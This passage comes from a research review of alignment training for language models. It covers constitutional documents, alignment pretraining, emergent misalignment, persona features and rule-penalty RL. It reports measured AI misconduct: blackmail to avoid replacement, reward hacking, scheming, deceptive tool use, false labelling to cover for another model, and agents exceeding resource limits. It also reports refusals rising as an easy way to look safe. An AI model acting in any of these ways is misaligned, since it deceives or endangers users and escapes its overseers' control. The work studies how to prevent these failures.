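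Blackmail was therefore closer to an unnamed failure for these documents than for the advice data. However, Kutasov and colleagues measured the blackmail rate for many mixtures of documents, so their best result may partly reflect selection.

Models learned the facts of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Models that recalled more of it also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorize the text. Still, the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

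To test whether the benefit would last, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. One had not been trained on the constitutional documents, and the other three had been trained on them and then fine-tuned in different ways. The benefit persisted on the blackmail-type scenarios, on questions about the constitution and on a simplified automated audit. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so it was an easier test than long training on mathematics or code.

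### Documents about good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of documents about AIs by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wrote questions that offer an AI a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For each of 2,671 questions, they generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, including news articles, research papers and film plots. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, where guessing would produce 50%.

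| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary web text. Both had the same chat and preference training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Oddly, the model trained with misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one. Adding the aligned documents only in the last tenth of base training achieved most of the benefit. The models were too small to test realistically as agents.

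OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat this on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. Each set of documents contained roughly 340 million tokens. All three copies then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

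On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On seven chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents mostly scored similarly. The first did better on the blackmail test, and the second did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On agentic tests for behaviour such as secretly breaking rules or cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

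Both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the copy trained without them on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. This explanation would also fit Tice and colleagues' odd result with misaligned documents.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results

The four main studies differ in almost every respect.

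| Study | Documents | Later training | Model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Explain a spec | Chat examples that follow the spec | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Email agents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discuss Claude's constitution; stories about good AIs | Ordinary chats; in one experiment, also reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Claude models | Blackmail and similar scenarios, audits |
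| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing between good and bad actions | Chat and preference training, including safety data | 6.9 billion parameters | Questions with two options |
| OpenAI | The same as Tice and colleagues | Reasoning training without safety data | Similar to o4-mini | Two-option questions, chat, agents |

Both companies' results point the same way on blackmail, the one test they both used. OpenAI's models trained on the documents did substantially better than the model trained without them, and documents about aligned AIs worked best. But Anthropic's main figures compare training with and without documents, while OpenAI's most discouraging result on chat tests is that documents about good and bad AIs had similar effects. Anthropic's improvement could also come partly from exposure to the subject of alignment. Training a version of the model on stories about bad AIs would test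 this.

The type of document could explain some of the remaining difference. Anthropic and Li et al. used documents that set out principles, while OpenAI's depicted fictional AIs making particular choices. But Anthropic's fictional stories also helped. Quantity is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic got a significant improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories.

Later training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's model was not trained on examples of good conduct after the documents, and Li and colleagues found that documents alone did much less than documents and examples together. Reinforcement learning may also matter. In a version of the trading experiment, Baines and colleagues found that the Charter documents gave a 34-point advantage after fine-tuning on examples but only an 8-point advantage after reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning reduced the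 benefit only slightly when the model could reason before it answered, so it may not explain the result for OpenAI's reasoning model.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to test each kind of document with each kind of later training on the same model. OpenAI also leaves open whether adding the documents earlier would help, and whether the documents make a model better at recognizing tests instead of better behaved.

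Implementation details probably matter too. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failed attempts to get midtraining to work on Gemini 3 Flash, which often severely reduced the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Eventually, training on chat examples improved results on all four safety tests, which differed from the training data in format or subject, and training on documents improved results on most of them.

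Documents are less likely to shape a model's behaviour when later training rewards the opposite. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They hoped that a model with this view could learn to cheat on coding tasks without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, its overall misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Giving the model a similar message as an instruction during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misalignment.

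In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models adopted those views after learning to cheat. They conclude that documents are better at creating new associations than at replacing existing ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

Khursheed and colleagues found that some good behaviour can survive opposing rewards. They rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks, and the models with constitutional training also learned to cheat on them. But on short written tasks unlike the coding ones, those models cheated only about half as often as the model without that training.

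## Reinforcement learning on general good traits

OpenAI's documents about good and bad AIs made little difference on most of its tests. Three months after publishing that result, researchers at the company reported much broader gains from rewarding good conduct directly. They hoped to reverse a known effect, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misconduct in training also misbehaves in areas the training didn't cover.

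### From insecure code to general misconduct

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not cause this behavior.

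Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model Betley and colleagues tested gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete, the effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Only two of twelve open models showed it in both of their training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

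Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learned to write insecure code before the misconduct spread. In five of the seven runs where it did spread, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. But they worked out when to stop by testing saved copies of the model for misalignment, so the remedy, like Just Train Twice, relies on a named failure for tuning.

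### The persona explanation

Why would flawed code lead to praise for Nazis? According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, and training on bad answers strengthens a bad character that it can already imitate. They looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret:

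1. Record the activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad answers.
2. Rank 2.1 million features by how much more active they became, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature to the original model's activity and subtract it from the misaligned model's, to see whether misconduct appears or disappears.

Ten features had strong effects. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned versions.

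Training models on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance made them misbehave in unrelated areas, as training on insecure code had. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car advice told a user who needed money to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect. This supports the persona explanation, because a reward is a single number and can't specify a villainous persona, so the model must already have had something like one.

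Later studies mostly support this account and add to it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that answers written in an evil character spread misconduct much more than answers that were merely wrong. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart.

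*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. A model seems to pick up a character more readily by answering as that character than by reading about it. This may also be why documents about good AIs worked best when examples of good conduct followed them.

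A model that does well on the usual misalignment questions can still be misaligned on other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Conditional misalignment* by training GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. They also trained a misaligned model on 10,000 examples of good chat, and it still misbehaved on prompts that resembled code. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code, but that score could be misleading too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues did not test the secure-code remedy, so it may work better.

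### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, published in November, looked for a regular pattern in the spread. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured the same behaviour on others. Across many training settings, the two rates followed a line,

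Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where p_trained is the rate on the subject used in training and p_other the rate on another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour carries over.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured a slope of 0.63 between the rates of unsafe answers about medicine and home repairs when they trained only the first three layers of the network, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose half of a model's medical answers and 20% of its home-repair answers are unsafe. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the first slope predicts a home-repair rate of 42%, and the second predicts 32%.

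In Mukherjee and colleagues' main comparison, the line explained at least 90% of the variation for all 14 pairs of subjects. Predicting the behaviour of a model left out of the fit was harder. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the median was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers. Common ways to restrain training, such as penalizing large parameters, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour. Training only the last layers reduced the slope for unsafe answers, but sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

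A developer could use such a line to estimate how far unsafe medical advice will carry over into other advice. But to fit the line, someone must already have named the behaviour, built a judge for it and measured it on both subjects in earlier models. The method could not have predicted that training on insecure code would lead a model to praise Nazis. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested only bad behaviour, so we don't yet know whether good behaviour follows similar lines.

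### Fifteen traits in 5% of the training

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried to make good behaviour generalise. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, willingness to accept correction or shutdown, caution about irreversible steps, and treatment of people that would still look fair if they swapped places. A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait in twelve domains, such as health, law, education and engineering.

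Each conversation comes with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user is drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. The model should withdraw the claim about the trial and avoid inventing other sources. In another, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a tour in 50 minutes, which would mean updating their software while most are working. The model should prefer a workaround or update only a few robots that are charging.

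The researchers used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and kept the usual training for the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, all on the usual training. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 out of 1 and the baseline scored 0.406.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 other evaluations of deception, reward hacking, sycophancy, health advice and similar matters. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and 30 of those gains were statistically significant. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points. The model did not improve on the other nine, and it did significantly worse on three of those. The researchers do not name the nine, which makes the result harder to judge, because becoming more deceptive would matter far more than asking a few more needless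 questions.

To check whether the conversations alone could explain the improvement, the researchers also trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model did on seven, so the improvement came from rewarding the traits.

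### Training on one subject and testing on others

If the traits carry over because they are general, the subject of the training conversations shouldn't matter much. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model only on health conversations and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17, with 14 significant gains, one significant decline and an average gain of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, but its score on the misalignment test from Betley and colleagues rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance.

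The opposite experiment left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved across ten evaluations of physical and mental health, some of which used criteria written by doctors.

The health-only model is the best evidence in the study that the training does more than teach good answers to familiar questions. Its training questions, on topics such as turmeric, don't cover how to behave when a coding test is impossible to pass honestly. The error bars account for variation between test questions but not between training runs, so a difference between two runs could be due to luck. However, three separate runs with rewards for the traits all did better than the baseline, while the run with rewards for helpfulness did not.

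### How large the gains are

Counting improvements gives a half-point gain the same weight as a thirty-point gain and doesn't show how much misconduct remains. In a separate analysis, the trait-trained model used tools deceptively in 67.8% of test cases, down from 91.3%. Scheming fell from 68.0% to 39.4%, but cheating on impossible coding tasks was about equally common in both models, at 49.7% and 47.3%.

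The gains were smaller on realistic inputs. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real conversations with OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model improved on 14 of them, but by an average of 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement. The model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, as Anthropic's models sometimes do. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

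Some of the improvement comes from refusing more often. Over the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, and in everyday chats it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusing is sometimes the right answer, but it is also the easiest way to look safe, as Anthropic's automated researchers discovered. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared scores on questions that neither model refused:

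| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Gain where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Following the Model Spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

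They report that the model still improved on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. But the average gain was 0.199 on their own seven tests of the trained traits and 0.061 on the other thirteen evaluations. The gain on coding tasks is large and can't come from refusals, while the gain on scheming almost disappears. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the training because it leaves out the questions where refusing was the better choice.

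### Resistance to harmful prompts and further training

The researchers also tried to undo the training. They told both models to play a careless medical adviser, then averaged each model's scores over five health evaluations. The baseline's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Telling them to be careful advisers helped both about equally, so the trait-trained model had not merely become worse at following instructions.

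Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The trait-trained model's health advice got almost as bad as the comparison model's, but the misconduct spread much less. Its score on general questions about alignment fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the comparison model. However, they point out that the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection.

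### What 53 named failures can show

All 53 evaluations test for failures that someone had already named, and several of the traits are the opposites of those failures. For example, one trait is pursuing the user's real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, and reward hacking is almost exactly the absence of that trait. A model that is truthful and accepts being shut down should do well on tests for deception and for blackmail to avoid replacement. This overlap isn't surprising, because the researchers and the people who wrote the evaluations both drew on the concerns of alignment research.

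Whether these failures were unnamed therefore depends on how specific a name has to be. The health conversations contained no coding tests, so by a strict standard cheating on code was unnamed. But the training rewarded a broad rule that forbids such cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their evaluations may share underlying features with the traits, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. If alignment depends on a few general tendencies, training them should improve many behaviours at once.

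Improvement on a known failure that the training did not cover is still evidence, because it could easily not have happened. If reinforcement learning taught a model only how to handle situations like those in its training, training on health conversations would have had no effect on code. The result makes that explanation unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the training affects every kind of failure or only those that involve dishonesty, carelessness or rule-breaking.

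If undiscovered failures resembled those covered by the 53 tests, the training would probably improve about five in six of them. But they may well be different, and the tests are not independent. Several test for deception and several for reward hacking, so the 53 results amount to far fewer separate observations.

OpenAI's own data are another reason for caution. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 of the company's models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between two evaluations. When they used 32 evaluations to predict how the models would rank on the remaining one, the average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288, or 0.165 after they removed differences in general ability. Good conduct in one respect thus predicts good conduct in another, but only weakly. But these models differ in many ways besides their traits, so deliberately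 changing the traits could have a more uniform effect than such comparisons suggest.

Some failures may come from too much of a good trait. Claude models gave false labels to protect another model's ethical refusals, a failure that researchers discovered only later. One of OpenAI's fifteen traits is noticing imbalances of power and protecting the weaker party. Rewarding this trait could conceivably make an agent more willing to interfere on someone's behalf, which a benchmark for deception towards users might not detect.

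OpenAI could find out by keeping the study's two models, which differ only in 5% of their reinforcement learning, and comparing them on any failure discovered later.

### Limits on authority, and where transfer weakens

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested their models on evaluations progressively further from the training data. Shen (2026) did something similar in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, also from November, with a much narrower kind of good behaviour, staying within one's authority. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks where an agent can reach the goal within the rules but earns more by breaking them. For example, the agent may have to complete computing jobs with a limited number of calls to an outside service, even though the service will accept more.

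The training reward is

R(τ) − λI(τ),

where τ is everything the agent did during the task, R is the reward for the work, and I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 if it did not. Shen set λ to 1. In one of the tasks used for testing, the best permitted strategy earns 0.87 and a strategy that breaks the rules earns 0.91. Subtracting 1 from the second makes it much worse than the first. The program that runs the task checks the rules exactly, so nobody needs a judge model or examples of good conduct.

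The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent broke a rule for the original model, a model trained on the work reward alone, and a model trained with the penalty.

| Test | Original model | Work reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited calls, as in training | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Separate limit for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Changing rules about evidence and approval | 33% | 47% | 11% |
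| Changing rules combined with changing permissions | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Budget limits, after training only on software repair | 63% | 74% | 63% |

The penalty's effect carried over almost completely to new wordings and new limits. In 288 attempts, the model trained with the penalty broke the limit in a way that earned more than any permitted strategy could only once, while the model trained on work alone did so 135 times. The penalty also helped with a new kind of restriction, a limit that applied to each account separately.

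The training also helped with some quite different rules. In the third row, the agent has to prepare something for release while the owner changes which test reports and approvals are valid. Although the agent had trained only on resource limits, it broke the rules a third as often as the original model. The benefit was much smaller when Shen combined these changing rules with permissions that the owner withdrew and later restored.

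The model in the last row was trained only on repairing software and reporting the results honestly, and it broke no rules in 48 attempts at such tasks. When given budget limits instead, it broke them exactly as often as the original model, but less often than the model trained on work alone. So the penalty prevented the harm that ordinary reward would have done, but it did not make the model more careful about budgets than it was before training.

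Knowing that the rule has changed is therefore not enough to predict how well the training will carry over. Training on resources helped with evidence, but training on evidence and reports did little for resources. A change of vocabulary could matter too. Shen gave the release task four sets of names and descriptions without changing the underlying computations. The model trained with the penalty finished the job without breaking the rules in 42 of 48 attempts when the task was about a warehouse, but in 22 of 48 when it was about public services. The original model also did worst on public services.

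The penalty was better at preventing the model from learning to exceed its limits than at correcting the behavior afterward. Shen continued training a model that had already learned to exceed its limits. With the penalty, the model still exceeded them in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for a copy trained further without the penalty.

In every test, Shen's agents also had instructions that stated the rules, which a model facing an unnamed failure would lack. The agent had never trained on approvals, but it could read that an approval had expired. It carried over a tendency to respect written rules. OpenAI's health-only model did not always have such a rule to read, which makes its improvement on code more surprising, though its tests were also less exact.
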